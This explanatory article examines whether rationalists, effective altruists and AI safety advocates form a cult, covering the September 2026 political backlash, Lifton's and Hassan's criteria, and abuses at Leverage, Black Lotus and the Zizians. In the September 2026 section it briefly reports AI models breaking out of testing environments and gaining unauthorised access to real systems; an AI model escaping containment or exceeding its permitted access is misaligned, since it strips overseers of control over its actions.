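# "Cult" as a charge against rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety advocates

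## Who makes the accusation, against whom, and what "cult" can mean

Critics often call people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) a cult or a new religion. The label is applied to three overlapping communities: the rationalists, the effective altruists and a looser body of AI safety advocates. Venture capitalists, journalists, bloggers and scholars on the left have used it, for different reasons and about different people. It spread widely in September 2026, during a political fight in the United States over whether to slow AI development.

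### The three communities

The rationalists take their name from an interest in reasoning well, and have no connection with the rationalism of Descartes or Leibniz. Their community formed in the late 2000s around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the Sequences, a long collection of essays on using probability and careful thought to correct one's own beliefs. They meet online at the forum LessWrong and in person at group houses and meetups in several countries. Many think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task, could destroy humanity.

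Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and work can do the most good. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities. The movement grew through universities and philanthropy, and its main causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. According to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, AI became prominent later, especially among "longtermists", who consider protecting future generations a top priority. A 2024 survey of the movement found that members were about 32 years old on average, and that roughly 70% were male and 70% left-leaning.

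AI safety advocates are people who work or campaign to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Many are also rationalists and effective altruists, but many are neither. The United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, for example, has called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety and is not known as a rationalist or effective altruist. Concern is wider still among the public. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

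Rationalists often identify as effective altruists, and the two movements share donors, such as the Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. But someone who gives to malaria charities may have no opinion about superintelligence, and a rationalist may not give to charity at all. It is also hard to say who belongs. Scribner notes that Anthropic, a leading AI company, had deep EA ties among its early staff and funders, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has not identified as an effective altruist. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former insider turned critic, counts Amodei "among the very first EAs" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Because membership is so unclear, critics can define the supposed cult as broadly as they like, and members can define it more narrowly when a scandal breaks.

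### The accusers and their targets

Accusers disagree about who is in the cult. Some mean a "doom cult" of people who want AI slowed or stopped. Others mean everyone who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people in every area) or superintelligence beyond it. This "AGI cult" includes the companies racing to build such systems and the accelerationists who want them to go faster. It also includes an investor who opposes the "doom cult" and wants no regulation, but expects AI to transform everything. Other critics target EA as a movement, as much for its money and influence as for its views on AI.

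In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) that the "AI risk cult" had all the marks of a "millenarian apocalypse cult", one that expects a total transformation of the world. Guzman (2023) pointed out in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* that AI was by then core to many of the start-ups Andreessen invested in.

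*The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), published in The New York Times on 4 August, brought the religious version of the charge to a general readership. The reporter, Cade Metz, built the article around Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley, California, that serves as the rationalists' unofficial headquarters. He called it a temple and described its stained glass, a Tuesday group that reads the Sequences "almost like a Bible study", and the yearly winter solstice gathering, where people sing about technology and hear warnings that everyone may die. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian at Villanova University, told him that religion is text, story and ritual, and that all of it applied here. Metz also reported other criticism, including claims of sexual harassment in group houses, but gave far more space to buildings, books and ceremonies.

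The word "cult" in the article comes from Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard whose book *Tech Agnostic* is about technology as a religion. Epstein pointed to the billions of dollars at stake and the lives transformed by the group's "eccentric vision", asked how much more "cult-y" the group would have to be to count as a cult, and answered, "Not much." He added that cultish and fundamentalist religions get people to neglect present problems for the sake of "some fantastical future".

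This is weak support for the word "cult". Any successful political party or company has large sums of money and wide influence, and neither shows how a group treats its members. Calling the future fantastical assumes what is in dispute, since rationalists think the danger is real and possibly close. Epstein is mostly interested in religion, and his target is much bigger than the people at Lighthaven. His essay *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* compares the technology world at large to a religion. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), he called the TESCREAL ideologies, an acronym for seven linked movements that include rationalism and EA, "incredibly religious" and more influential than most religions in the world today.

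Rationalists objected to the framing. Zack M. Davis, who writes on LessWrong, interviewed Metz eight days after publication to put criticisms to him, and posted the edited transcript as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting*.

### September 2026 and after

By the following summer the argument had moved from magazines into national politics. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at the two companies for three years, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote on X that both firms were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees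 publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. That Saturday Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed him.

President Trump answered on Monday 14 September with six social media posts. According to RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (Basu, 2026), he called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia, and spoke of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He also told a conference of technology investors in Los Angeles by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over". David Sacks, his AI adviser, had already described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials; "doomer" is a hostile name for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. Basu also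 reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the latest wave of alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, with an election approaching.

A Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

None of these lines contains the word "cult", and most of them make a different accusation. Trump and Sacks were alleging fraud. People behind a hoax or a psyop know that what they say is false, whereas cult members believe it. Evidence that AI safety advocates are sincere would therefore weaken the fraud allegation, but it would not weaken the cult charge and might even support it. Only Michael's talk of a deep-rooted ideology comes close to the cult charge.

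Others from opposite political camps did use the word that month. The libertarian magazine Reason titled a podcast episode "Is Effective Altruism Really a Doom Cult?" Ed Zitron, Cal Newport and Adam Becker, writers sceptical of the AI industry's claims, discussed an "AI safety cult" on a podcast of their own. Torres called EA "a dangerous cult", repeating the title of a long essay from December 2025.

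Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, turned the charge against the industry. Her "AI cult" consists of billionaires and companies who expect to build an all-knowing superintelligence. Her chief example is Musk, whose company SpaceX pitched that prospect to investors. She thinks the believers want to automate away human labour and replace democracy with oligarchy. Her complaint is about power, so the fact that some believers also want safety rules would do little to reassure her.

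The word has stayed in use since. In October Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, wrote that the field's true centre is a sex cult around Yudkowsky and that everyone else working in it is "in effect, a smokescreen". On that reasoning, pointing to researchers unconnected to the group could not weaken the charge, because they would count as part of the smokescreen. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published in late November by the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), opens instead with "AI 2027", a published scenario in which a superintelligence releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone. The opening also cites the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, a well-known rationalist blogger, who has put the odds of human extinction by AI at one in five to one in three. Someone can think the forecast absurd without any theory about the forecasters'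 social life. Pinker had expressed scepticism about such scenarios as early as 2018.

### Who drove the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, written for the newsletter *Model Republic*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out how much of the September reaction was spontaneous. Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies, so he is not a neutral observer. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that were spreading criticism of AI safety advocates. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling EA a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", attacking METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

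Johnston found that versions of these arguments had been around for a long time, but that each spiked just after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He attributes much of the activity to accounts with ties to the AI industry or the White House. These include the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, the *All-In* podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Andreessen's firm, which funds some of the political advocacy. Johnston also lists frequent posters with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few critics on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismiss the fears as industry hype. Some other commentators' ties to the industry or the White House were uncertain.

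The timing is the more persuasive part of Johnston's case, though one would expect a sudden burst of posts after a huge news event with or without coordination. Because he went looking for accounts that pushed the narrative, his sample cannot show what share of all criticism comes from people with a stake in the industry. He concedes that AI safety groups are well funded and run message campaigns too. Even if paid lobbyists had written every "doomer cult" tweet, whether the groups mistreat anyone would be a separate question, which depends on what "cult" means.

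### What the word can mean

In everyday speech, "cult" is an insult for a group whose devotion looks excessive to outsiders. People apply it to diets, exercise classes and companies. No test determines whether the insult fits, so there is little to refute, and much of what Johnston collected is probably no more specific than this.

A more serious sense is the high-control group, one that governs its members' conduct, information, relationships and exit. The best-known criteria come from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. In the 1950s he interviewed people who had gone through political "thought reform" in Communist China, and in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) he described eight features of such an environment:

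- Milieu control: the group governs what people hear, read and say to one another.
- Mystical manipulation: leaders stage experiences that seem spontaneous or fated.
- Demand for purity: the world divides into pure and impure, and members can never be pure enough.
- Confession: members must disclose their faults, and the group gains a hold over them.
- Sacred science: the doctrine is beyond question and also passes for exact science.
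- Loading the language: stock phrases and jargon cut thought short.
- Doctrine over person: when someone's experience conflicts with the doctrine, the experience has to give way.
- Dispensing of existence: the group decides whose lives count, and outsiders fall short.

Lifton was describing prisons and closed colleges, and he and others only later applied his criteria to religious groups. That difference matters for a community that exists mostly on a website, because readers can leave, but it matters less for someone whose job, housing and friends all come from the same few hundred people.

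Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church who became a counsellor to people leaving such groups, condensed similar ideas into the BITE model, which stands for control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. Hassan lists practices under each heading, such as dictating where members live and how they spend money, discouraging outside sources, forbidding doubts, and teaching members to fear what will happen if they leave. The model is easy to apply, which also makes it easy to over-apply. Armies and boarding schools meet a fair number of the items, and no fixed score separates a cult from a demanding institution. Hassan himself published a book called *The Cult of Trump* in 2019.

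Sociologists of religion mostly avoid the word "cult" and write of "new religious movements" instead. Some earlier sociologists used "cult" as a technical term for a group with novel beliefs, in contrast to a "sect", which splits from an established church. After more than 900 members of the Peoples Temple died at Jonestown, Guyana, in 1978, the word came to imply danger, and scholars who used it seemed to have judged a group before studying it. Most new religions are small and harm nobody. The neutral term leaves open whether a group is harmful and whether its beliefs are true.

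Many of the same scholars dispute "brainwashing", the idea that a group can override a person's will by psychological technique. Eileen Barker, a British sociologist, studied recruitment to the Unification Church for *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). She found that about nine in ten people who attended its residential workshops did not join, and that most who did join left within a couple of years. In 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a task force's report on deceptive persuasion by cults because it thought the report lacked scientific rigour. Some sociologists think the rejection went too far. Benjamin Zablocki argued that brainwashing was never a good theory of why people join, and should be used instead to explain why some committed members find it so hard to leave. Barker's figures are compatible with his view, since they contain little information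 about the minority who stayed. What happens to members who doubt, disobey or leave is therefore the useful evidence for judging a real group.

The accusation against rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety advocates runs together three claims that call for different evidence:

- **Control.** The communities govern their members' lives as high-control groups do. Testimony from members and former members bears on this, along with facts about money, housing, work and the cost of leaving.
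- **Religious belief.** What they believe about superintelligence is religious in form, with its own salvation and apocalypse. Here the evidence is the content of the beliefs and the way people hold them, and a positive answer would not show that anyone was harmed.
- **Dismissal.** Their warnings about AI can therefore be set aside. This is a claim about what follows from the other two, and a group could bully its members, or sing hymns to the future, and still be right about a danger. Gyges's subtitle states it without the "therefore": "These people shouldn't make policy."

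## Whether the communities control their members as cults do

The best evidence of control comes from a few small groups in and around the rationalist community, some of which seriously harmed their members. This does not show that the wider communities control people's lives in a similar way, since they contain thousands of people, many of whom know one another only through a website or a conference.

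*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, by Ozy Brennan, is the fullest study of the small groups. It appeared in the magazine *Asterisk* in August 2025. Brennan, an animal welfare researcher and a rationalist, talked to ten people with ties to the groups and to others who remembered the community's early years. The interviewees included Brennan's exes, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These relationships got Brennan franker answers than most journalists would get, but they also make the study an insider's judgement of friends. Brennan counts "perhaps half a dozen" groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless, and calls the bad ones "dysfunctional" to avoid arguing over the word "cult".

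### Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians

Leverage Research, a Bay Area organisation founded by Geoff Anders, tried to develop a complete theory of human psychology. Its researchers used their first attempt, Connection Theory, to draw diagrams of one another's minds. They also practised "belief reporting", which meant resolving to tell the truth and then stating what one "really" believed. A passing irritation could lead someone to report not loving a partner and end the relationship. Later the researchers came to think that mental processes could spread between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, but many came to believe that the occult was a real force. Deciding who would fetch the groceries meant working around colleagues' beliefs about magic. The organisation eventually split into factions that fought one another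 with rituals.

Zoe Curzi, a former member, had described this in her October 2021 essay "My Experience with Leverage Research". She wrote of "debugging" sessions of two to six hours in which her subgroup tried to identify a demon that a rival group had planted in their minds. She also described symptoms of trauma that continued after she left. Anders apologised to her publicly. In the discussion that followed, some people objected to treating him as the only culprit, and Brennan's interviewees also said there was no single wrongdoer. In the worst research groups, a trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might herself be losing sleep to panic attacks from sessions she had undergone.

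Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival in Nevada, depended much more on one man, its leader Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist. Dill built a system of ideas partly on the role-playing game *Mage: The Ascension*, and his supposed insight into it gave him power over the others. He taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves, and he picked apart outsiders' choices to expose their hidden motives. One interviewee thought this teaching did more damage than the sexual violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust anyone again. Another still cherished the time he spent in the camp while Dill was away.

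The third group, the Zizians, is the one that made national news. Brennan calls them a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists; authorities name Jack "Ziz" LaSota as their leader. Read (2025), in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults*, wrote that the group was "implicated in at least six murders". ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) counts six deaths, and two of the dead were Zizians themselves. The deaths occurred in three states:

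- **California.** One Zizian died during an attack on a landlord, Curtis Lind, in 2022. Lind, the main witness against several members, was himself killed in January 2025. Prosecutors accuse Maximilian Snyder of murdering him.
- **Pennsylvania.** Rita and Richard Zajko died of gunshot wounds at home on New Year's Eve 2022. In June 2026 prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murder, burglary and conspiracy. She denies any part in it, and in court filings has suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself.
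- **Vermont.** A US Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and a Zizian died in a shootout after a traffic stop on 20 January 2025. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty. Her lawyers questioned the accuracy of police accounts, as Keays (2026) reported in *‘Substantial concerns’*. She was still awaiting trial in late September 2026, when the judge held the first hearing in over a year and complained about the slow exchange of evidence, according to Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*.

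LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank also face gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland, and Zajko is charged with supplying the gun that killed Maland. LaSota's lawyers reject the name "Zizian" and deny that she and her friends formed a cult.

### Brennan's explanation

According to Brennan, the Sequences seem to promise that there is an art of thinking better, and that whoever learns it can become successful and happy and join the small elite who will shape humanity's future. Brennan thinks this is untrue, and that some of the people it attracts hope for an authority who will perfect their thinking and give them a part in saving the world. They find ordinary people whose techniques amount to introductory statistics and a good therapy workbook, which leaves them open to anyone who claims to have more.

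Many members of these groups had little to fall back on. Some were mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay for a bed in the Bay Area. Members were also particularly likely to be transgender people, whose families often cut them off. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many such groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organisation, depending on whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. Not every vulnerable member came to harm. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and he got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on it. He learned to program, recovered, and now works as a programmer and donates to charity.

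Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing what a belief implies and acting on it, and "agency", which means pursuing a goal even if that breaks the rules. Brennan credits such habits with rationalists' early and correct views on COVID-19. The same habits cause trouble when the idea is wrong, especially if the person has taken it on trust. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

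Brennan's main example is the Zizians' version of decision theory, the study of rational choice. They held that one should always escalate when threatened. Such a rule is attractive because nobody gains by threatening a person who is certain to fight back. It fails if the other side doesn't know about it or won't back down, as armed police generally won't. Brennan thinks the violence followed directly from this belief, which members had defended years earlier, and notes that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If that is right, nobody needed to control him. But Brennan admits that the group has no former members to ask and that any account of it is speculative. The explanation also holds only if Zizians did what they are accused of.

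Many academics who study abusive groups treat beliefs as secondary to threats, isolation and lack of sleep. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that in their case the beliefs mattered more. They may be right, though people do not always judge their own motives accurately.

Several interviewees also blamed consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. Dill convinced some followers that he would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that almost any sacrifice of their time, money or bodies was therefore worth it. The prospect of human extinction from AI raises the stakes much further. People who believe AI threatens extinction may struggle to see the point of being a nurse or a novelist, yet most people cannot become AI researchers. Some of these believers attach themselves to any project that might help, or spend their days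 trying to fix whatever in their own heads prevents them from being useful.

Brennan's best evidence is how the groups spent their time. People from Benton House remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. People from the bad groups remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let down one's comrades. Similarly, within Leverage, the team that started a cryptocurrency did better than the teams that spent their time debugging one another. This compares rationalists with other rationalists, so the community's shared beliefs cannot explain the difference. However, the long conversations could be a result of the groups' problems rather than the cause, since people who are already fighting tend to talk about it for hours.

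Isolation made matters worse. When a follower objected to something Dill had done, he would consult several others and send whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector. Leverage's researchers lived together, dated one another and relied on the organisation to provide meals and transport and even handle their post, while its research groups kept their work secret from each other. Leverage's bad reputation among other rationalists added to the isolation, because its researchers had to defend their employer at parties and gradually stopped going.

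### Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

Taylor's account concerns institutions much closer to the centre of these communities than Leverage. She posted it on LessWrong in October 2021, shortly after Curzi's essay appeared. It covers her time at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking. She argued that much of what Curzi had described at Leverage had parallels there. She described secrecy, colleagues who expected the world to end fairly soon, and the fear that one's own ideas could help bring that about. She linked these conditions to a psychotic episode she had in 2017.

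Scott Alexander, the rationalist blogger, replied that Taylor had left out an informal circle she had belonged to, and he put much of the blame on that circle. Taylor disputed his version. Others who had worked at the two organisations said her description did not match their experience. The secrecy is not in doubt, because MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most new research private by default, saying that publishing could speed up dangerous AI. This is control of information, though weapons laboratories and drug companies also keep research private.

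Brennan thinks that CFAR sometimes blurred the lines between developing its courses, managing staff and giving therapy, but never nearly as much as Leverage did. CFAR tested most new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped those that did not seem to help.

### The missing base rate

Read called rationalism "a breeding ground for so many cult-like objects". To show that rationalists are unusually prone to forming such groups, one would have to divide the number of groups, half a dozen, by the number of people in the community and the years it has existed, then compare that rate with the rate among similar people elsewhere. Nobody has a firm count of rationalists, and nobody keeps a register of abusive group houses among, say, yoga teachers, start-up employees or evangelical students.

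Whether the number of Zizian deaths seems high could depend on the comparison group. Suppose there are 10,000 rationalists. The United States has in recent years had roughly five to seven homicides a year for every 100,000 people, so 10,000 random Americans would commit about six in a decade. The Zizian deaths look unremarkable by that standard, but the number would look very high for software engineers. The general population is a poor match because rationalists are mostly well-educated people with professional jobs, who seldom kill anyone, and because random homicides are not committed by friends who share a doctrine. However, all the Zizian deaths trace back to one small group, and a single cluster is a poor basis for estimating a tendency.

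Attention also distorts the count of harmful groups, because those involving rationalists are more likely to be noticed. One of Brennan's interviewees suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Magazines run profiles when people with a theory of rational choice stab a landlord, but not when waiters sharing a flat are abusive. Rationalists also write at length online about their own troubles. None of this shows that harmful groups are only as common among rationalists as elsewhere. Brennan's account of how the groups went wrong could be correct even if other subcultures produce just as many such groups.

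### Testing the wider communities

In "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", from 2007, Yudkowsky argued that any group with a cause, even a good one, drifts towards cultishness unless its members keep working against it. "Cultish Countercultishness", from the same year, criticises people who nervously ask whether a group is a cult and want to hear "no". He thought it better to look for particular faults, since groups do not divide neatly into cults and everything else. Despite his warnings, some of the groups Brennan studied drew on readers of these writings.

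A high-control group usually has a leader whom members must obey. Among rationalists, Yudkowsky comes closest to being one, but Brennan found that he had stayed out of community building, including Benton House and the organisation that now runs Lighthaven. She also found that he keeps company with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation. These findings contradict the picture of him running a cult from his bedroom. Effective altruists do tend to defer to more experienced members, but Brennan thinks the worst result is poorly considered opinions about charities. Torres would cite Sam Bankman-Fried as a worse one. William MacAskill took him to lunch in 2012 and persuaded him to "earn to give", which means taking a lucrative job in order to donate more, and Bankman-Fried is now serving 25 years in prison for fraud. But even disastrous career advice is a form of influence,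 well short of the command a leader has over members who must obey.

*EA 1.0 vs EA 2.0*, a post on the movement's own forum, says that Leverage, which it calls a cult, organised the first EA Summit in 2013 and gained "full control" of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2018, when a Leverage member became CEA's chief executive. Leverage's early presence in EA belongs in a history of the movement. But a charity's chief executive answers to its trustees, and one appointment does not show that Leverage controlled CEA, let alone a movement with hundreds of local groups.

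Some members are much more isolated than others. Someone who reads LessWrong in Warsaw and works at a bank is about as isolated as any other blog reader. In the Bay Area, members may have rationalist housemates, employers, partners and friends, and the community has its own school, choir and holidays. Members point out that Mormons and many immigrant communities live much like this without anyone calling them cults. Members can also honestly deny nearly all the warning signs on a popular checklist, though they might concede that many of them feel they are never good enough. A devout member of a strict church could do the same, so these denials are weak evidence against the charge.

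Some critics think newcomers do not know what they are joining. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* cites the researcher Mollie Gleiberman, who claims that EA attracted people with global poverty while reserving discussion of its real core, existential risk, for insiders. High-control groups often hide their true purpose from recruits. But the claim is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's later conduct. In 2022 he promoted a book about the far future on *The Daily Show*, with a publicity budget that Torres puts at up to $10 million.

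Much of Torres's case concerns money. Their December 2025 essay tried to show in detail how the movement "instantiates a cult", and in September 2026 they attacked its leaders' luxuries. CEA's parent organisation spent $18.5 million on a manor house near Oxford, and Torres says most effective altruists learned of the purchase only from Torres's tweet. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* calculates that the same money could have saved 3,458 lives through malaria prevention. The charge of hypocrisy and poor disclosure is fair. However, cults typically enrich their leaders with their members' money, while most of the big money in EA has come from a few billionaires and been passed down as salaries and grants. Ordinary members who pledge a tenth of their income choose which charities receive it, and the pledge is not legally binding.

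Members can also depend on the communities for jobs and grants. In February 2023 TIME published the accounts of seven women who described harassment, coercion and sexual assault in and around EA. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people and checked the accounts against messages and other witnesses. Many of the women stayed anonymous because so few people controlled the jobs and grants they needed. One said that a man who helped place promising students in sought-after jobs flew her to Britain for an interview and put her up in his home, where he told her he needed to masturbate before seeing her.

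These communities have welcomed criticism of their ideas more readily than complaints about people, which complicates the standard reply that they welcome dissent. A commenter on *Structural flaws in the EA movement*, a critique posted on the EA Forum, points out that CEA has paid people to attack EA's ideas. But when Keerthana Gopalakrishnan wrote on the forum in November 2022 that EA's culture was hostile to women, one reader called her post "bigoted" against polyamorous people and another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment". She took it down. She told TIME that effective altruists get used to overriding gut feelings "because they're not rational", which is close to what Lifton meant by putting doctrine over person. A woman quoted in *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* said her peers treated male leaders' misconduct as a minor flaw compared with the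 threat of an AI apocalypse.

Julia Wise, who handled such complaints at CEA, told TIME she had received about 20 a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable remarks to much more serious matters. She asked how one could tell "a community problem" from "a Bay Area problem", given that EA has no membership list. This is the base-rate problem again. One of TIME's sources partly supports her in *Why I Spoke to TIME Magazine and My Experience as a Female*, which blames Silicon Valley at large, with its male-dominated firms, investor connections and hacker-house parties. But Wise's point does not cover what happens inside EA's own institutions. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, a former employee says a colleague at CEA wrote and circulated a document with a sexualised description of her rape, which had happened outside work. Two independent legal reviews and a settlement followed.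 Her account is evidence about how an employer treated a complaint, and many organisations that are not cults are also bad employers.

The last test is what happens to people who leave. Some former rationalists call themselves "post-rationalists" and still go to the same parties. In *The sad decline of effective altruism*, an early supporter of the giving pledge complains that the movement has "become entangled with cults", but the complaint is about EA's direction, not about being unable to leave. Torres, who promoted longtermism for about a decade before turning against it, had a harder time. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, they describe what followed, including anonymous threats. Torres's reliability is disputed, and *Émile P. Torres's history of dishonesty and harassment* accuses them of misconduct while condemning any threats. One woman who spoke to TIME lost friends after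 making an accusation, often through text messages so similar that there might have been "a template".

Some of Leverage's researchers had depended on it for work, housing and friends, and were helpless when they left. Nobody knows how many people in the wider communities are in that position. EA's regular surveys mostly reach people who are still involved, so they miss many of the former members whose answers would matter most.

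## Whether belief in superintelligence is a religious belief

Most churches let their members come and go, so belief in superintelligence could be religious even if nobody controls the believers.

### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison began in science fiction. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described the Singularity, the supposed point at which machines smarter than people improve themselves and change the world in ways no one can predict. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, a character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* called it "the Rapture for nerds", a reference to the moment when many evangelicals believe Christ will lift the faithful to heaven. MacLeod denies having coined the phrase. The novelist Charles Stross, who also used the phrase in a book title, called transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through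 technology, "a warmed-over Christian heresy" in *Dude you broke the future* (2018).

Some scholars have taken the comparison with religion seriously. In the article *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), which he expanded into a book in 2010, Robert Geraci compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He found three elements in both: alienation from the world as it is, hope for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies to live there. The writers he studied, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, hoped that people would escape death by copying their minds into machines. The anthropologist Beth Singler studied LessWrong, and in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* she described some of its members' expectations as "implicit religion", a term for commitments that work like a religion among people who would reject the label.

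Timnit Gebru and Torres made the comparison political. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their paper in the journal *First Monday* is mostly about eugenics. They argue that the race to build AGI continues the eugenicists' project of producing superior humans, and that engineers should build systems with a defined purpose, which they can test. Torres called TESCREAL a "secular religion" that promises immortality and a paradise without suffering in an interview with Religion News Service. Torres, who grew up evangelical, has said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole".

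### Cohn's marks of millenarian belief

Almost any two systems of belief have something in common, so a stricter test than resemblance is useful. Norman Cohn, a historian of medieval sects that awaited Christ's kingdom on earth, supplied one in *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957). He wrote that millenarian movements expect a salvation that is collective, on earth, imminent, total, and brought about by supernatural means.

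Cohn used "collective" to mean that the faithful would be saved as a group. Superintelligence would also affect everyone at once, but believers would usually get no special treatment. Yudkowsky thinks that if anyone builds it with anything like present methods, everyone will die, including the people who predicted it. Moravec's vision was closer to the religious one, since he imagined machine minds spreading through space while humans who stayed on Earth risked being eaten. Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them, also offers rescue only to those who sign up.

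The beliefs fit the "on earth" criterion fairly well. Both the hopes and the fears concern the physical universe rather than an afterlife, although the writers Geraci studied looked forward to a virtual world and many rationalists hope to settle other galaxies.

They also fit "imminent", which for Cohn meant both soon and sudden. Kurzweil predicts the Singularity for 2045, and "AI 2027" has a year in its title. The expectation of sudden change comes from an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. But many AI safety advocates expect slower change, and forecasters usually spread their probabilities over many years.

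Cohn's term "total" applies differently to optimists and pessimists. Cohn's believers expected "no mere improvement on the present" but perfection, and Kurzweil's hopes for an end to death and hunger come close to that. Yudkowsky expects an equally total change, but one that saves nobody. In the Book of Revelation, destruction clears the way for a new Jerusalem, whereas in the usual AI doom scenario nothing good for humans follows. Rationalists do hope for a splendid future if people first avert the disaster. Conditional prophecy has religious precedents, however. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, writes as a Mormon that scripture allows prophecies of disaster to be read as warnings that encourage people to work against the disaster.

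The biggest difference is in the role of the supernatural. An early edition of Cohn's book specified agencies that believers "consciously" regard as supernatural, and few people who expect superintelligence believe in such agencies. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, more than nine in ten members expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (Balwit, 2026) reports a running joke at Bay Area parties that AI researchers are "building God". Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, has met nobody who means it literally.

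Stross answers that the miracle is there in disguise, and counts numerous places in the Singularity story where "and then a miracle happens" would fit. Grba (2025) makes a similar complaint in *Insidious Imaginaries*, saying that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats a superintelligent machine as plausible without explaining how it would emerge. This is unfair to Bostrom, who spends a chapter on possible routes, including self-improving software and the scanning of human brains. Any of these routes might fail, but a gap in a technical argument is a reason to doubt the argument and doesn't make it religious.

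The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues made a better version of the objection in 2012. They argued that belief in the Singularity was "fideistic", or held on faith, because neither proof nor observation supported it, though they added that the Singularity might still happen. Forecasters have much more to observe now, including measurements by the testing organisation METR of how long a software task AI models can complete, but they still have to extrapolate to systems that nobody has built.

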